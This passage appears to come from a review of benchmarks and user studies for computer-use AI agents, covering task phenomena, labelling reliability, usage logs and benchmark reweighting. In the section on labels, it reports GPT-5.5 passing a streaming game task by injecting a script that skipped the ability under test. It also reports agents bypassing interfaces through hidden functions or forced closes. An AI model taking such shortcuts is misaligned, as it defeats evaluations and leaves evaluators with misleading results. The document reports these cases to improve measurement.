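| Cross-source reasoning | Reconcile facts from several places, such as emails and bank records | 46 (42.6%) |
| Visual-spatial precision | Get positions, shapes, alignment or timing exactly right | 45 (41.7%) |
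| Implicit-state inference | Find needed information that the instruction doesn't mention | 43 (39.8%) |
| Multi-item state tracking | Keep many rows, records or events correct | 43 (39.8%) |
| Conflict disambiguation | Decide which of several contradictory sources to trust | 39 (36.1%) |
| Multimodal editing | Edit or produce images, video, sound or 3D models | 30 (27.8%) |
| Tutorial following | Apply a guide, video or earlier example to a new case | 22 (20.4%) |
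| Dynamic environment | Change plans when new information arrives | 10 (9.3%) |
| Streaming interaction | Act on a screen that keeps moving | 6 (5.6%) |
| Proactive interaction | Notice a gap or error and ask the user | 6 (5.6%) |

The 290 tags average about 2.7 per task. Some of them reflect difficulties the team had to plan while building the tasks, such as a message programmed to arrive midway through.

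In conflict disambiguation tasks, the sources contradict one another, whereas in VenusBench-Mobile's conflict category, the user's instruction doesn't match the phone. In one task, an accountant wants the agent to fill in purchase orders using rules a manager has posted in a team chat. While the agent is working, the manager raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and names a different approved vendor. The agent has to recognise that the new rules override the old ones and correct any entries it has already made.

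Proactive interaction is the only one of the ten tags that depends mainly on what the user has left out or got wrong. Its six tasks make up 5.6% of the benchmark, whereas 47% of VenusBench-Mobile's tasks concern the form of the request. The true number may be higher, because Yuan and colleagues tested the simulated user on 20 tasks that they describe as involving proactive interaction. They don't explain why only six have the tag.

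Yuan and colleagues call these phenomena common in real workflows, but they count only their own tasks, so neither 5.6% nor 36.1% is an estimate of how often the phenomena occur in real work. They advise readers to treat the results by phenomenon as diagnostic, not comprehensive.

### One expense claim, four difficulties

In the paper's main example, a user wants to claim the costs of a machine-learning conference they attended and a talk they gave at Stanford. The receipts are in an email inbox, the charges are in a bank account, and the expenses guide is already open. Yuan and colleagues use this one request to illustrate four phenomena.

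The task involves tutorial following because the agent must first read the guide, which gives a code for each type of expense, such as 10120 for conference airfare. The agent then needs cross-source reasoning to match the receipts to the bank charges. A receipt for four nights in Menlo Park lists $1,846.00 for the room, $260.61 for service and $247.38 in tax, and the agent has to use the total, $2,353.99. The environment is dynamic because a new email can arrive and change what the user should claim. The task also calls for proactive interaction if a document is missing or two records conflict, because the agent should then check with the user before submitting the claim.

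The paper also uses the task as an example of a fifth phenomenon, implicit-state inference. The form requires an employee number and a cost centre, which the agent can find only by opening an earlier claim.

One published run took 493 steps and ended with a submitted claim and a partial score of 0.76. The agent lost marks over the location used for the daily allowance and some images missing from the attachments. Neither error is obviously connected to a late email or an unasked question, and the published summary of the run mentions no such email or question. A simple average for each category would still count the 0.76 under dynamic environment and proactive interaction, as well as under tutorial following.

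### Handled, blocked or untested

To avoid this, Yuan and colleagues gave each run a separate label for every phenomenon in the task. The label is "handled" if the agent reached the difficulty and dealt with it, including by a workaround that fits the task. It is "blocked" if the agent failed because of the difficulty. It is "untested" if the agent never got that far, failed for an unrelated reason or took a shortcut past the difficulty. A run can therefore be blocked for one phenomenon and untested for another.

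A raw score can make an agent look better than it is. GPT-5.5 completed three of the six streaming tasks (50%), its highest rate for any phenomenon. One of the six uses Chrome's built-in dinosaur game, where the player must react to a moving scene. GPT-5.5 added a script to the page that read the picture and pressed the keys automatically, instead of playing from screenshots. The label for this task is "untested" because the script avoided the delay between seeing and acting that the task was meant to test. This appears to be one of the three completed tasks. If so, only the two successes in the other five tasks could be evidence of the ability that streaming tasks are meant to test.

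A raw score can also count a success as a failure. Opus 4.7 completed one of the six proactive tasks. In another, the user was applying for a form needed for a US student visa. The agent noticed that the bank certificate showed $12,000 when the programme cost $18,000, asked for a new one and submitted the application. The label is "handled", and the paper attributes the remaining lost marks to a fault in how the scoring script compared values. Without that fault, the agent would have completed two of the six tasks instead of one.

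Shortcuts are common enough to affect other categories too. GPT-5.5 bypassed the visible interface in 27 of its 108 runs and Opus 4.7 did so in 45, for example by calling a website's hidden functions or forcing a program to close. Each of these runs has to be judged individually, because whether the shortcut makes it uninformative depends on the difficulty being tested.

### How far the labels can be trusted

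Yuan and colleagues don't say who or what assigned these labels, and they don't report a measure of agreement between labellers. A full audit of 290 tags for three agents takes 870 labels, many of which are not obvious. The team says a data file lists every label, so other researchers could label a sample independently and measure the agreement.

One likely source of disagreement is where to draw the line between a workaround and a shortcut. In a hotel-booking task, the agent has to close a pop-up that keeps moving. The paper uses this task as an example of one that is "structurally impossible" for agents working from screenshots, because the button has moved by the time they click. Yet Opus 4.7 got past the pop-up and received the label "handled". The published note doesn't explain how.

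It is also unclear how to label a run in which the agent never notices a difficulty. The paper's "untested" label includes runs that "never diagnose the mechanism". If that covers an agent that submits a visa application without noticing the missing $6,000, the run would not count as a failure of proactive interaction, even though that category is meant to capture such failures.

The word "because" is also hard to apply when a run contains several mistakes. In the purchase-order task, MiniMax M3 missed a late approval, changed a row it was supposed to leave alone, and listed rejected purchases. Its label for dynamic environment is "blocked", but it would have lost marks for the altered row even if every message had been there from the start. GPT-5.5 also overwrote that row by editing the spreadsheet's underlying file, an error that has little to do with late messages.

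An experiment could settle such cases better than reading the runs. Researchers could repeat the purchase-order task with all the manager's messages present at the start and measure how much the score improved. Huang and colleagues used such matched versions in AM-Bench to isolate the effect of unclear instructions. Labelling requires no new runs, but it shows only that a difficulty and a failure occurred together in a way that looked causal to the labeller.

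### Two findings that the raw scores don't support

Yuan and colleagues conclude that all current agents are weak at recovering and keeping track of hidden state, which is information that the instruction doesn't give directly. They name four phenomena that depend on it and say these score lowest. The four are marked with an asterisk in the table, where the numbers of completed tasks are calculated from the published percentages.

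| Phenomenon | Tasks | Opus 4.7: partial score | Opus 4.7: completed | GPT-5.5: partial score | GPT-5.5: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming interaction | 6 | 36.1% | 2 | 57.8% | 3 |
| Tutorial following | 22 | 43.2% | 2 | 37.5% | 2 |
| Visual-spatial precision | 45 | 43.9% | 6 | 51.2% | 5 |
| Multimodal editing | 30 | 44.0% | 4 | 47.0% | 2 |
| Dynamic environment* | 10 | 45.1% | 3 | 46.2% | 3 |
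| Conflict disambiguation* | 39 | 48.0% | 6 | 51.4% | 8 |
| Implicit-state inference* | 43 | 50.4% | 8 | 47.3% | 6 |
| Proactive interaction | 6 | 52.0% | 1 | 43.1% | 1 |
| Multi-item state tracking* | 43 | 52.5% | 5 | 50.6% | 6 |
| Cross-source reasoning | 46 | 52.9% | 6 | 52.4% | 6 |

None of the four is among Opus 4.7's four lowest partial scores, and only one, dynamic environment, is among GPT-5.5's. Some completion rates were even higher for tasks in a category than for the rest. Opus 4.7 completed eight of the 43 tasks that required implicit-state inference (19%) and seven of the other 65 (11%). GPT-5.5 completed eight of the 39 tasks with conflicting sources (21%) and six of the other 69 (9%).

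The conclusion may still be right. Hidden state could block agents more often than anything else does, and agents could still score well on those tasks because the rest of the work is easy. The labels are meant to show this, and the paper presents them in a chart. But then the evidence is the share of blocked runs, and "lowest-scoring" is the wrong description.

Yuan and colleagues also find that GPT-5.5 is better at visual work and Opus 4.7 is better at judging when to involve the user. They base this on raw partial scores, which they warn can be misleading. GPT-5.5 has higher partial scores in visual-spatial precision and multimodal editing, but Opus 4.7 completed more tasks in both categories. In proactive interaction, Opus 4.7 leads by nine points of partial credit across six tasks, but each agent completed only one of the six.

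Length is another possible explanation for failures. GPT-5.5 completed 24% of the tasks that people were expected to finish within 45 minutes and none of the 17 longest. If tasks with conflicting sources also tend to be longer, their scores will reflect both the conflict and the length.

### Predicting results without categories

If agents had very different strengths across the ten phenomena, their results would be hard to predict from a single measure of ability. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* analysis tried this with a Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing:

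*p* = σ(*θ* − *z* + *c*)

Here *p* is the probability that an agent succeeds, *θ* is its ability and *z* is the task's difficulty. The term *c* apparently adjusts for test conditions, such as the amount of reasoning allowed. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.

The laboratory fitted the formula to 80% of 1,835 results and tested it on the rest. When one success and one failure were chosen at random, the formula gave the success a higher probability 93.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It predicted this well even though it can't represent an agent that edits video well but never asks questions, so such differences probably matter little for predicting which tasks an agent completes.

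The phenomena can still be useful, because a difficulty value shows that a task is hard but not why, and an engineer needs to know why to improve an agent. The test was also fairly easy. The data cover 21 conditions but only eight models, so the data used to fit the formula probably included many of the same models attempting the same tasks under other settings.

### From tasks to occupations and wages

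Yuan and colleagues also estimated the economic value of the work their tasks represent. They used GPT-5.5 to help write rules for a set of occupation families, each with keywords, typical applications and descriptions of activities. A program compared every task with the rules and chose the best match, which linked the task to a broad group in the US occupational classification. It labeled each match as high, medium or low confidence. Generic tasks such as managing files often got a low rating because they could belong to several occupations.

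The team then approximated economic output using the wage bill, the total pay of everyone in an occupation. Document preparation has the largest share of the mapped value, at 23.8%, followed by software and databases at 17.8% and finance and operations analysis at 16.3%. A study that compares 43 benchmarks with US jobs also uses employment data as an outside check on what benchmarks cover.

A wage bill is a poor measure of how often people need help with a task. It is the number of workers multiplied by their average pay, so 100,000 people earning $150,000 count the same as 500,000 earning $30,000. If everyone in both groups wanted help with one task a day, the second group would make five times as many requests. The wage bill also covers all the work in an occupation, including meetings and phone calls. Matching one spreadsheet task to finance doesn't show what share of financial work involves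 that kind of spreadsheet, or whether analysts would want an agent to do it.

This measure fits unpaid tasks especially badly. OSWorld 2.0 includes booking a vaccination and reserving a hotel room for a holiday in Paris. Many people do these tasks for themselves, without wages, and might gladly delegate them.

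## Studies that watch people ask for help

Knowing which jobs people would delegate, paid or unpaid, doesn't tell us how they would ask for help. To find out, researchers can give people a task and an assistant to instruct, then record what they say. They can also record people working alone and note when they get stuck. In all four of the main studies here, the researchers set the tasks, so the results are much better evidence of how people ask than of what they would ask for.

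### Ten people directing an assistant by voice

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *RealWebAssist*, recruited ten people on a US university campus, with an average age of 20. Each spent 40 minutes telling an experimenter what to do in a web browser, while the experimenter worked the mouse and keyboard. They gave 1,885 spoken instructions in 107 tasks on 66 websites, or about 18 per task and one every 13 seconds. Typical tasks were buying an outfit for a formal event and planning a five-day trip to Japan. GPT-4o proposed the tasks and the researchers filtered them, so the share that involve shopping, about a third, doesn't show how often people want help with shopping.

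Many of the instructions make sense only to someone who can see the screen or remembers what came before.

| What the user says or asks for | What the assistant needs to know |
|---|---|
| "Select the cheapest one" | The prices on the screen |
| "Click the last item" | Which items the user has looked at |
| "Go back and select the one to the right" | Which product the user chose earlier, and where it was on the page |
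| The same order on another delivery site, to compare prices | What was in the order |
| Hotel dates, in one short instruction | How the user picked flight dates in an earlier task |

These users left out words, but the assistant could recover the meaning without asking. In AmbiBench, by contrast, only the user knows the missing details. A benchmark of vague instructions could reasonably include both kinds, but they require different behaviour from the agent.

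The participants also changed their minds. In the paper's main example, a user picks the cheapest product, checks its reviews, then goes back and chooses the one beside it. Nobody had told the user to do this, so it is direct evidence that people revise requests as they learn more. Ye and colleagues call references to earlier steps "very common" but don't count them or the changes of mind. Three annotators checked the correct place to click for every instruction and ended in full agreement, which makes the answers reliable but doesn't test whether people would agree on which instructions are ambiguous.

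The number of rounds is weaker evidence because the researchers imposed it. They asked participants to imagine helping a friend use a website remotely, to give one instruction at a time, and to wait until the operator had finished. These instructions ruled out interruptions and discouraged participants from requesting a whole trip in one sentence. The setup also didn't allow dialogue, so the recordings can't show how people would answer an agent's questions.

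The models tested are now old. At each step, most received the instruction, the current screenshot and a text summary of the last ten steps, then chose where to click. In the final version of the paper, Ye and colleagues report that the best combination, OpenAI's o3 with a second model to locate items on the screen, got 76.7% of steps right but completed only 14.0% of tasks, compared with 93.4% for a human operator.

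Those first two figures differ because one wrong click fails the whole task. An agent with an independent 76.7% chance of getting each of 18 instructions right would complete fewer than 1% of tasks (0.767¹⁸ ≈ 0.008), so o3's successes were probably concentrated in short or easy tasks. o3 misread the instruction in 56.7% of its errors and clicked in the wrong place in the rest. In one case, a user who had opened two search results in new tabs asked to look at "the first one we just opened", and the model chose the first search result instead of the first new tab.

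### Novices who get stuck

In *GUIDE*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded 54 novices working without an agent in ten programs, including Photoshop, PowerPoint, Premiere Pro and Excel. The 120 recordings total 67.5 hours. Participants worked for at least 20 minutes on an open-ended task, such as designing a film poster or a chart for a small project, and said what they were thinking as they went.

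The team sorted what people were doing into nine behaviour states, including performing actions, exploring options, frustration, debugging and seeking external help. Three of the researchers drafted a list of states after watching software videos online, and Gemini 2.5 Pro separately produced one from the new recordings. The team then combined the two lists and checked the result against the whole collection.

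Gemini also drafted the labels, using the video and the spoken commentary. Two people recruited online then checked and corrected them, with 96.1% agreement. They saw Gemini's label and reasoning before deciding, which makes high agreement easier to reach. It is unclear whether the figure compares the two people with each other or with Gemini.

The team identified moments when someone needed help by looking for people turning to Google, YouTube or ChatGPT, and for remarks such as "How do I align this?" They also included moments when the user was clearly confident. Gemini described the help needed and wrote three wrong alternatives for a multiple-choice test. The researchers reviewed these items and kept 78.89%, about 1,000 in all.

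The models in the test saw the video without the commentary. The last column shows the best score when they also received information about the user.

| What the model had to do | Score without skill | Best score from video | Best score with extra information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the behaviour state (nine options) | 11% | 44.6% | 45.6%, given the previous state |
| Choose the user's immediate goal (four options) | 25% | 71.4% | 72.6%, given the state |
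| Decide whether the user needs help | 66%, by always answering yes | 69.8% | 87.9%, given the state and goal |
| Choose the right help (four options) | 25% | 55.0% | 82.8%, given the state and goal |

On the yes-or-no question, seven of the eight models did worse than a program that always answered yes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest from video on the three other tests but detected only 8.9% of the moments when users needed help. According to the supplement to *GUIDE*, the models identified frustration only 7% of the time and usually labelled it as purposeful action or exploration.

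Yang and colleagues conclude that knowing the user's state and goal greatly improves assistance, but some of the improvement probably comes from hints in the labels. In the help test, 415 of the 416 frustration labels appear to belong to moments marked as needing help, so a model told that the user is frustrated can answer yes on that basis alone. The goal can also reveal which kind of help is needed. In one example, a user is struggling to put words on a bakery logo. The right option is to find the text tool and the wrong ones concern layers and backgrounds, so anyone told that the goal was to add text could choose correctly without watching the video.

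### What the recordings imply for function assistance

People in these recordings wanted to know what software could do and how to do it. One Canva user wondered aloud whether the program could set an element to an exact size, then asked, "How do I do that?" The first question resembles app capability discovery in VenusBench-Mobile, and the second resembles operation explanation. A Google Sheets user who couldn't find a feature typed a question into ChatGPT and read the instructions.

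The recordings don't show whether these people wanted an explanation or just wanted the job done. People might naturally mutter "How do I do that?" in either case when nobody is there to do it for them. Yang and colleagues cite earlier research in which users preferred guidance from an agent to having it take over completely, but they didn't offer their participants that choice. A direct test would give stuck users both a "show me" and a "do it" button.

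People also asked these questions in the middle of their work. Someone with a half-finished poster may need advice that depends on which layer is selected, whereas VenusBench-Mobile's question about extracting an archive has a general answer. A more realistic function-assistance task could start from a document in which the user has already made a mistake.

In the supplement, seeking external help accounts for 649 of the 12,382 behaviour labels, or 5.2%, about one label every six minutes. Frustration, debugging and seeking help together account for 21%. But the researchers recruited novices and deliberately made the tasks challenging, so these shares are probably much higher than in everyday work. The labels also describe what people were doing, and only some of those moments would lead to a request.

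### When a person plays the agent

Wizard-of-Oz studies avoid the limits of current agents by having a person secretly play the agent. AppWorld-UL and MobileWorld do the reverse, with a real agent and a model playing the user. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026) used a Wizard-of-Oz study to check a taxonomy of what designers should consider when people work with an agent.

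The team, mostly from Apple, began with nine existing agents, two of which came in two versions. They watched demonstrations and used each available agent for 30 minutes. They then showed a draft taxonomy to eight designers, engineers and researchers, and asked them what was missing. The final version has 21 subcategories in four groups: the user's query, explanations of what the agent is doing, user control, and the user's expectations.

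Several subcategories correspond to kinds of request. "Ambiguity" covers user mistakes, missing details and references that could apply to several things on the screen. Another subcategory distinguishes a single query at the start from a conversation with follow-ups. User control includes stopping or pausing the agent. Function assistance is less prominent, but the description of agent capabilities mentions navigation and tutorials.

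Twenty people then used a chat window to work with what they thought was an agent but was actually a researcher. Each did six tasks that involved booking a holiday rental or shopping online. According to a fuller report on the same study, *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the researcher also asked for their reactions during normal, error-prone and risky runs. One researcher then assigned 612 quotations from the transcripts to the subcategories and found nothing that needed a new one.

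This is evidence of coverage because participants had a chance to raise something the designers had forgotten. If a share *q* of users would mention a missing consideration during a session, the probability that none of 20 would is

(1 − *q*)²⁰

The chance that the study missed a consideration is less than 0.1% if 30% of users would mention it, but about 36% if only 5% would. The study can rule out having missed a consideration, with 95% confidence, only if at least 14% of users would mention it. These figures assume that the participants resemble users in general and that the researcher would recognise a new idea.

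The tasks also limit the result because nobody edited a document, changed a phone setting or asked how an app works, so needs specific to those situations had little chance to appear. The researchers built ambiguity, errors and risk into the tasks, so people's reactions to them don't show how often they arise naturally. The subcategories are also broad. "Contextual factors", for instance, includes the user's device, goals and mental state, so it could cover many remarks that might otherwise have suggested a new subcategory.

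A second researcher reviewed 103 of the quotations and would have labelled 19 of them (18%) differently. After discussion, the two changed only one of the original labels. The review is a useful check on labelling agreement, although the second researcher could see the first one's labels. The sample came from quotations that already had a subcategory, so the review isn't a second check on coverage. Testing coverage would require another person to read the uncoded transcripts and look for remarks that fit no existing category.

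### Beginners using Operator and Manus

For *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) first collected 102 products marketed as AI agents from directories, lists and web searches, leaving out tools for specialists. Two of the researchers coded the advertised uses and grouped them into three categories: orchestration (operating other software), creation (producing things such as slides) and insight (research and advice).

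Companies advertised information retrieval for 98 of the products, recommendations for 44, automation for 36 and direct control of an interface for only 18. The list includes Netflix and Spotify's AI DJ because Shome and colleagues wanted to capture how companies use the word "agent". These counts describe what companies offer, and a company may advertise a feature because it is easy to build. The categories also describe what a product does, so they can't show whether people phrase requests vaguely or change them later.

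In the user study, 31 people in the United States each attempted two of three tasks with OpenAI's Operator or a rival product, Manus. The tasks were planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a talk and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal development. Most participants used chatbots regularly, but all were new to agents.

Participants differed on how much to put in the first message. Some wrote one long, detailed prompt because they thought leaving anything out would cause problems. Others described only the first step, expecting to continue from there, but the agent treated that step as the whole job. An opening request can therefore look complete when the user means it as the start of a conversation. AmbiBench has no such case because it fixes the full goal in advance.

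People also left things out without realising it. One participant said of details that seem obvious to a person, "it doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it". Others knew what they wanted but couldn't easily put it into words. Choosing a flight might depend on air miles, the number of stops and the time of day, with each preference affecting the others. Several people preferred to pick the flight themselves. A benchmark that removes one item from a list of requirements doesn't reproduce this difficulty, because its simulated user can still state the item perfectly when asked.

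Participants found it awkward to work with the agent over several rounds. One wanted "a pause button if it's going off the rails". Manus accepts new messages while it is working, but some users didn't notice this or feared that a message would make it lose progress, so counting interruptions in a log would understate how often people wanted to interrupt. After poor first drafts, some participants thought starting again would be quicker than asking for changes, and others wanted to edit the slides by hand. One complained that removing a block of text seemed to take longer than creating the other seven slides.

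Handing control back to the user also caused confusion. Operator asked people to take over to log in to Google Slides, and one participant thought they were being asked to make the slides themselves: "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me." MVISU-Bench gives an agent credit for contacting the user at a login screen, but users may also need to understand why the agent has stopped and what to do next.

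Shome and colleagues agreed on these themes through discussion and don't report how many people used each way of prompting. In their ease-of-use ratings, which are out of 100, Manus averaged 90.6 for slides and Operator 69.8, but Operator scored higher for holidays, with 88.8 to Manus's 78.0. Each average comes from only 10 to 13 ratings, so the sizes of the gaps are uncertain. If the pattern is real, which agent seems easier to use overall depends on how much weight each kind of task gets.

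### Support for the request forms, and the missing weights

Vague instructions and multi-round requests have the strongest support, because people produced both without a designer removing details or scripting a change of mind. Wang and colleagues also report ambiguous instructions and open-ended queries among the requests in Computer Agent Arena, where users set their own tasks. The evidence for mid-execution interruption is mostly that people wished for it. There is good evidence that people need function assistance in unfamiliar desktop software, but less evidence that they ask an agent for it. Conflicts between an instruction and the device have the weakest support. The Apple team's taxonomy includes user mistakes, but the study wasn't designed to measure how often people make them.

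None of the four studies gives a frequency that a benchmark could use to weight its task categories. GUIDE reports that 66% of moments needed help, but that figure reflects which moments the researchers selected. ElderBench's breakdown of phone requests comes closer, but it covers only one age group in one country.

Researchers could get more from recordings that already exist by labelling the form of each request. RealWebAssist looks large enough, with 1,885 instructions, but they come from ten people, and one person's instructions tend to resemble one another. A standard formula for the effective sample size is

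*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *n* is the number of instructions, *m* is the average number per person and *ρ* is how strongly one person's instructions resemble one another, with 0 meaning no more than anyone else's. Even a small *ρ* of 0.05 would reduce the 1,885 instructions to the equivalent of about 180 independent ones.

Computer Agent Arena is more promising because its 2,201 votes came from 1,058 people, or about two each. With the same *ρ*, its requests would be equivalent to nearly 2,100 independent ones. Wang and colleagues have released the data, but any shares calculated from it would still be based on people trying out agents on a borrowed computer. They may ask for different things when the files, accounts and money are their own.

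## Comet's usage logs and US job data: two outside checks

Logs from a commercial product record what people ask an agent to do with their own files, accounts and money. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) studied such logs from Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent that the search company Perplexity launched in July 2025. The researchers, who work at Perplexity and Harvard, categorized every agent request from 100,000 randomly chosen agent users. Benchmark designers didn't write these requests, so they provide an outside check on the topics that benchmarks cover. US employment data provide a second check, at least for tasks people do at work.

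### From logged requests to 90 tasks

Yang and colleagues counted a request only if the agent took control of the browser or acted in a connected app, such as an email program. They then built their categories in six steps:

1. They took a random sample of requests and turned each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
2. They grouped the embeddings with an algorithm called K-means.
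3. They sampled requests from each group, joined them into one text and summarised it to find out what the group had in common.
4. They examined the resulting labels and merged, split, trimmed or expanded them by hand.
5. When a large share of requests ended up under "Other", they grouped those requests again to look for missing categories.
6. They had a classification model label all the requests using the finished taxonomy.

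K-means looks for groups that minimise

Σ ‖*x*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ‖²

where *x*ᵢ is the embedding of request *i* and *μ*ᵢ is the average embedding of its group. The algorithm starts with K provisional centres and puts each request in the group with the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its group and repeats until the groups settle. Someone has to choose K in advance, and a larger K gives narrower groups. Yang and colleagues don't report their choice, though it matters less because they reshaped the groups by hand. Human judgement therefore shaped these categories too, but unlike VenusBench-Mobile's designers, the team applied it to requests that people had actually made.

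The finished taxonomy has six topics, 25 subtopics and 90 tasks. Suppose a user asks the agent to unsubscribe from promotional emails that arrive more than twice a month. The topic is productivity, the subtopic is email management, and the tasks are finding emails and unsubscribing from them.

### Better agreement with the classifier than between people

The team checked the classifier on 1,000 requests. It matched the reference labels on 89% of topics and 83% of subtopics. Among requests whose topic and subtopic both matched, it also matched the task 81% of the time, so it matched all three labels for about 68% of requests (0.832 × 0.813).

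To make the reference labels, two or three annotators labelled each request independently. They all agreed on the main topic and subtopic for 630 of the 1,000 requests (63%), and the research team chose the labels for the other 370. Yang and colleagues blame most of the disagreements on uneven work by the annotators. Some requests probably also fit more than one category. For example, YouTube is the most common website for both research and video requests, and a request for a summary of a recorded lecture could fit either category.

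The classifier gave the same topic 97% of the time when the team ran it repeatedly, so its mistakes are mostly consistent and won't cancel out in a large sample. Jansen and colleagues used their program's known errors to correct the shares of web searches it produced, but Yang and colleagues report no such correction. An error of two or three percentage points would matter little for productivity but a lot for travel, whose share is under 7%.

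Only 3.4% of requests remained under "Other", and another 0.7% had a topic but no subtopic. Coverage is high partly because the team kept adding categories when too many requests were left over. Some categories are also very broad. Account management, for instance, includes a request to group browser tabs by subject. Applying the taxonomy to another company's logs would be a harder test.

### What people asked Comet to do

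| Topic | Share of requests | Largest subtopics, as shares of all requests |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity and workflow | 36.2% | Documents and forms 7.8%, account management 7.4%, email 5.7% |
| Learning and research | 20.8% | Courses 12.9%, research 7.9% |
| Media and entertainment | 15.8% | Social media and messaging 6.7%, videos 3.2%, games 3.1% |
| Shopping | 10.0% | Goods 8.9%, services 1.0% |
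| Jobs and careers | 7.1% | Professional networking 3.6%, job applications 3.5% |
| Travel and leisure | 6.7% | Flights and transport 2.7%, lodging 1.8%, itineraries 1.7% |
| Other | 3.4% | – |

The most common task, help with course exercises, appeared in 9.4% of requests. About a quarter of all requests concerned shopping, travel, social media, or banking and investments, but VenusBench-Mobile has no apps for any of these. Phone users very likely want help with at least some of them, though the mix may differ.

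People seldom asked the agent to complete a transaction. Of the requests about flights and transport, 93% involved searching and 9.5% involved booking. Of those about lodging, 5.5% involved booking. Of those about goods, 20% involved adding items to a cart, but purchases don't appear in the published list, which omits tasks below 5%. A benchmark in which every shopping task ends with an order would therefore test something Comet's users rarely requested. They may have wanted to choose for themselves, or may not have trusted the agent with their money.

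### What the logs leave out

Enthusiastic early users strongly influenced these shares. People with access from launch day made up 4% of Comet's users but sent 19% of the agent requests. In a survey of early users, the typical respondent was a man aged 35 or older with a full-time job in technology. The mix also varies greatly by occupation. Learning and research accounted for 43% of students' requests but only 14% of those from managers and entrepreneurs. The study ran from July to late October, and Perplexity opened Comet to university students in September, so a log from another season might contain much less coursework.

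The team excluded business accounts, so the 30% figure for professional requests probably understates use at work. It also excluded requests that triggered more than one call to the browser or a connected app, because a single call made the user's intent easier to infer. Yang and colleagues describe multi-call requests as rare, but these may be the most likely to combine several jobs. A separate classifier decided whether a request needed browser control. In validation it caught 90% of suitable requests, so about one in ten would be missing.

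People also ask only for what they think an agent can do. The version of Comet's agent in the study worked in a single web environment. The day after the study ended, Perplexity began replacing it with one that could handle several tabs. Users also seem to have changed their requests as they gained experience, since their first requests were about travel and media more often than their requests overall were.

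The taxonomy doesn't measure how users word their requests. The classifier read a rewritten description of what the user wanted, which drew on earlier requests in the conversation and the website the user was on. The rewriting can add information the user left out. For example, "Order it again" might become "reorder the user's last grocery delivery", which hides the vagueness of the original.

Another reason function assistance is likely to be missing is that the data only counts requests in which the agent controls the browser or acts in an app. If someone asks how to do something in an app and the agent just explains it, the request isn't counted. Such questions could be common among Comet's users without appearing in the data.

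Researchers can learn more about the form of requests by counting the agent's questions. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compared two other Perplexity products: Search, which mostly answers questions, and Computer, an agent that carries out long tasks using connected tools. According to Jeremy Yang's summary of the paper, Computer paused for the user's input in 38% of sessions. It asked for approval in 24.2% and an open clarifying question in 16.9%. Users stopped a run in 3.7%.

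These figures are rare but indirect evidence of how often missing details and interruptions arise in real use. An agent that always guessed would never ask for clarification, even when requests were vague, and a person who stops a run may be giving up rather than changing the request. The figures also appear to come from sessions that began with nearly the same request in both products, and those sessions may not be typical.

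### Reweighting a benchmark by real use

If *s*ₖ is an agent's success rate in category *k* and *b*ₖ is that category's share of the benchmark, the overall success rate is

Σ *b*ₖ*s*ₖ

To estimate the success rate in real use, a researcher can replace *b*ₖ with *w*ₖ, the category's share of real requests. The result changes by

Σ (*w*ₖ − *b*ₖ)*s*ₖ

The first version of StepFun's AndroidDaily is a convenient example because the company published the share of tasks in each scenario. The table matches those scenarios with the closest categories in Comet's logs. The matching is approximate, and the two agents' success rates are hypothetical.

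| AndroidDaily scenario | Closest Comet requests | Share of benchmark | Share of all Comet requests | Share of matched requests | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transportation | Travel, except restaurants | 33% | 6.3% | 19% | 80% | 40% |
| Shopping | Goods | 26% | 9.0% | 28% | 60% | 60% |
| Social media | Social media and messaging | 18% | 6.7% | 21% | 50% | 50% |
| Entertainment | Other media | 16% | 9.1% | 28% | 40% | 80% |
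| Local services | Restaurants and other services | 7% | 1.4% | 4% | 60% | 60% |
| None | Productivity, learning, careers and "Other" | 0% | 67.5% | – | Unknown | Unknown |

With the benchmark's own weights, Agent A scores about 62% and Agent B about 55%. With weights from the matched Comet requests, A falls to 56% and B rises to 60%, so the ranking reverses. AndroidDaily gives transportation twice as much weight as entertainment, but Comet's users asked for help with entertainment more often than with transportation.

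The change in an agent's average score can't exceed the share of weight that moves between categories multiplied by the gap between the agent's best and worst category scores. In this example, about 16% of the weight moves and each agent's scores span 40 points, so neither average could shift by more than 6.5 points. An agent that scored the same in every category would keep the same average under any weights.

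The Comet requests with no counterpart in AndroidDaily are a much bigger problem. Agent A would complete about 18% of all Comet requests if it failed every unmatched request, and about 86% if it completed every unmatched request. Reweighting can't narrow that range because AndroidDaily has no scenario for productivity, learning or careers.

Reweighting also assumes that the tasks within each category resemble what people request. If AndroidDaily's transportation tasks involve booking a ride and Comet's users mostly want to search for flights, the success rate for one may not predict the success rate for the other. The weights also need to come from the population the forecast is about. StepFun designed AndroidDaily for Chinese phone users, so predicting how well an agent would serve them requires logs from Chinese phones, not from a desktop browser used worldwide.

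### Matching 43 benchmarks with US jobs

Employment data include work that people haven't yet thought of giving to an agent. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks with a US government database of 1,016 occupations. The database groups the occupations into 23 job families and lists the tasks in each occupation. It also describes 41 general work activities, such as getting information. Wang and colleagues call these activities skills.

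The 43 benchmarks include OSWorld, the phone benchmark SPA-Bench and the original AppWorld, along with many that test programming or scientific work. They don't include any of the phone benchmarks built from user intent. The findings are therefore more about agent benchmarks in general than about computer-use benchmarks.

Wang and colleagues mapped 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks. They sampled the larger benchmarks in small batches until further batches added few new categories. ColBench, WorkArena and WebShop supply 68% of the full collection but only 14% of the sample. Sampling kept these three from dominating the results, but the published shares therefore don't describe the full collection.

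For each sampled task, GPT-5 received the instruction and a list of categories, and named every job category and skill that applied. It gave a usable job category for 91.2% of the tasks and a usable skill for 95.5%.

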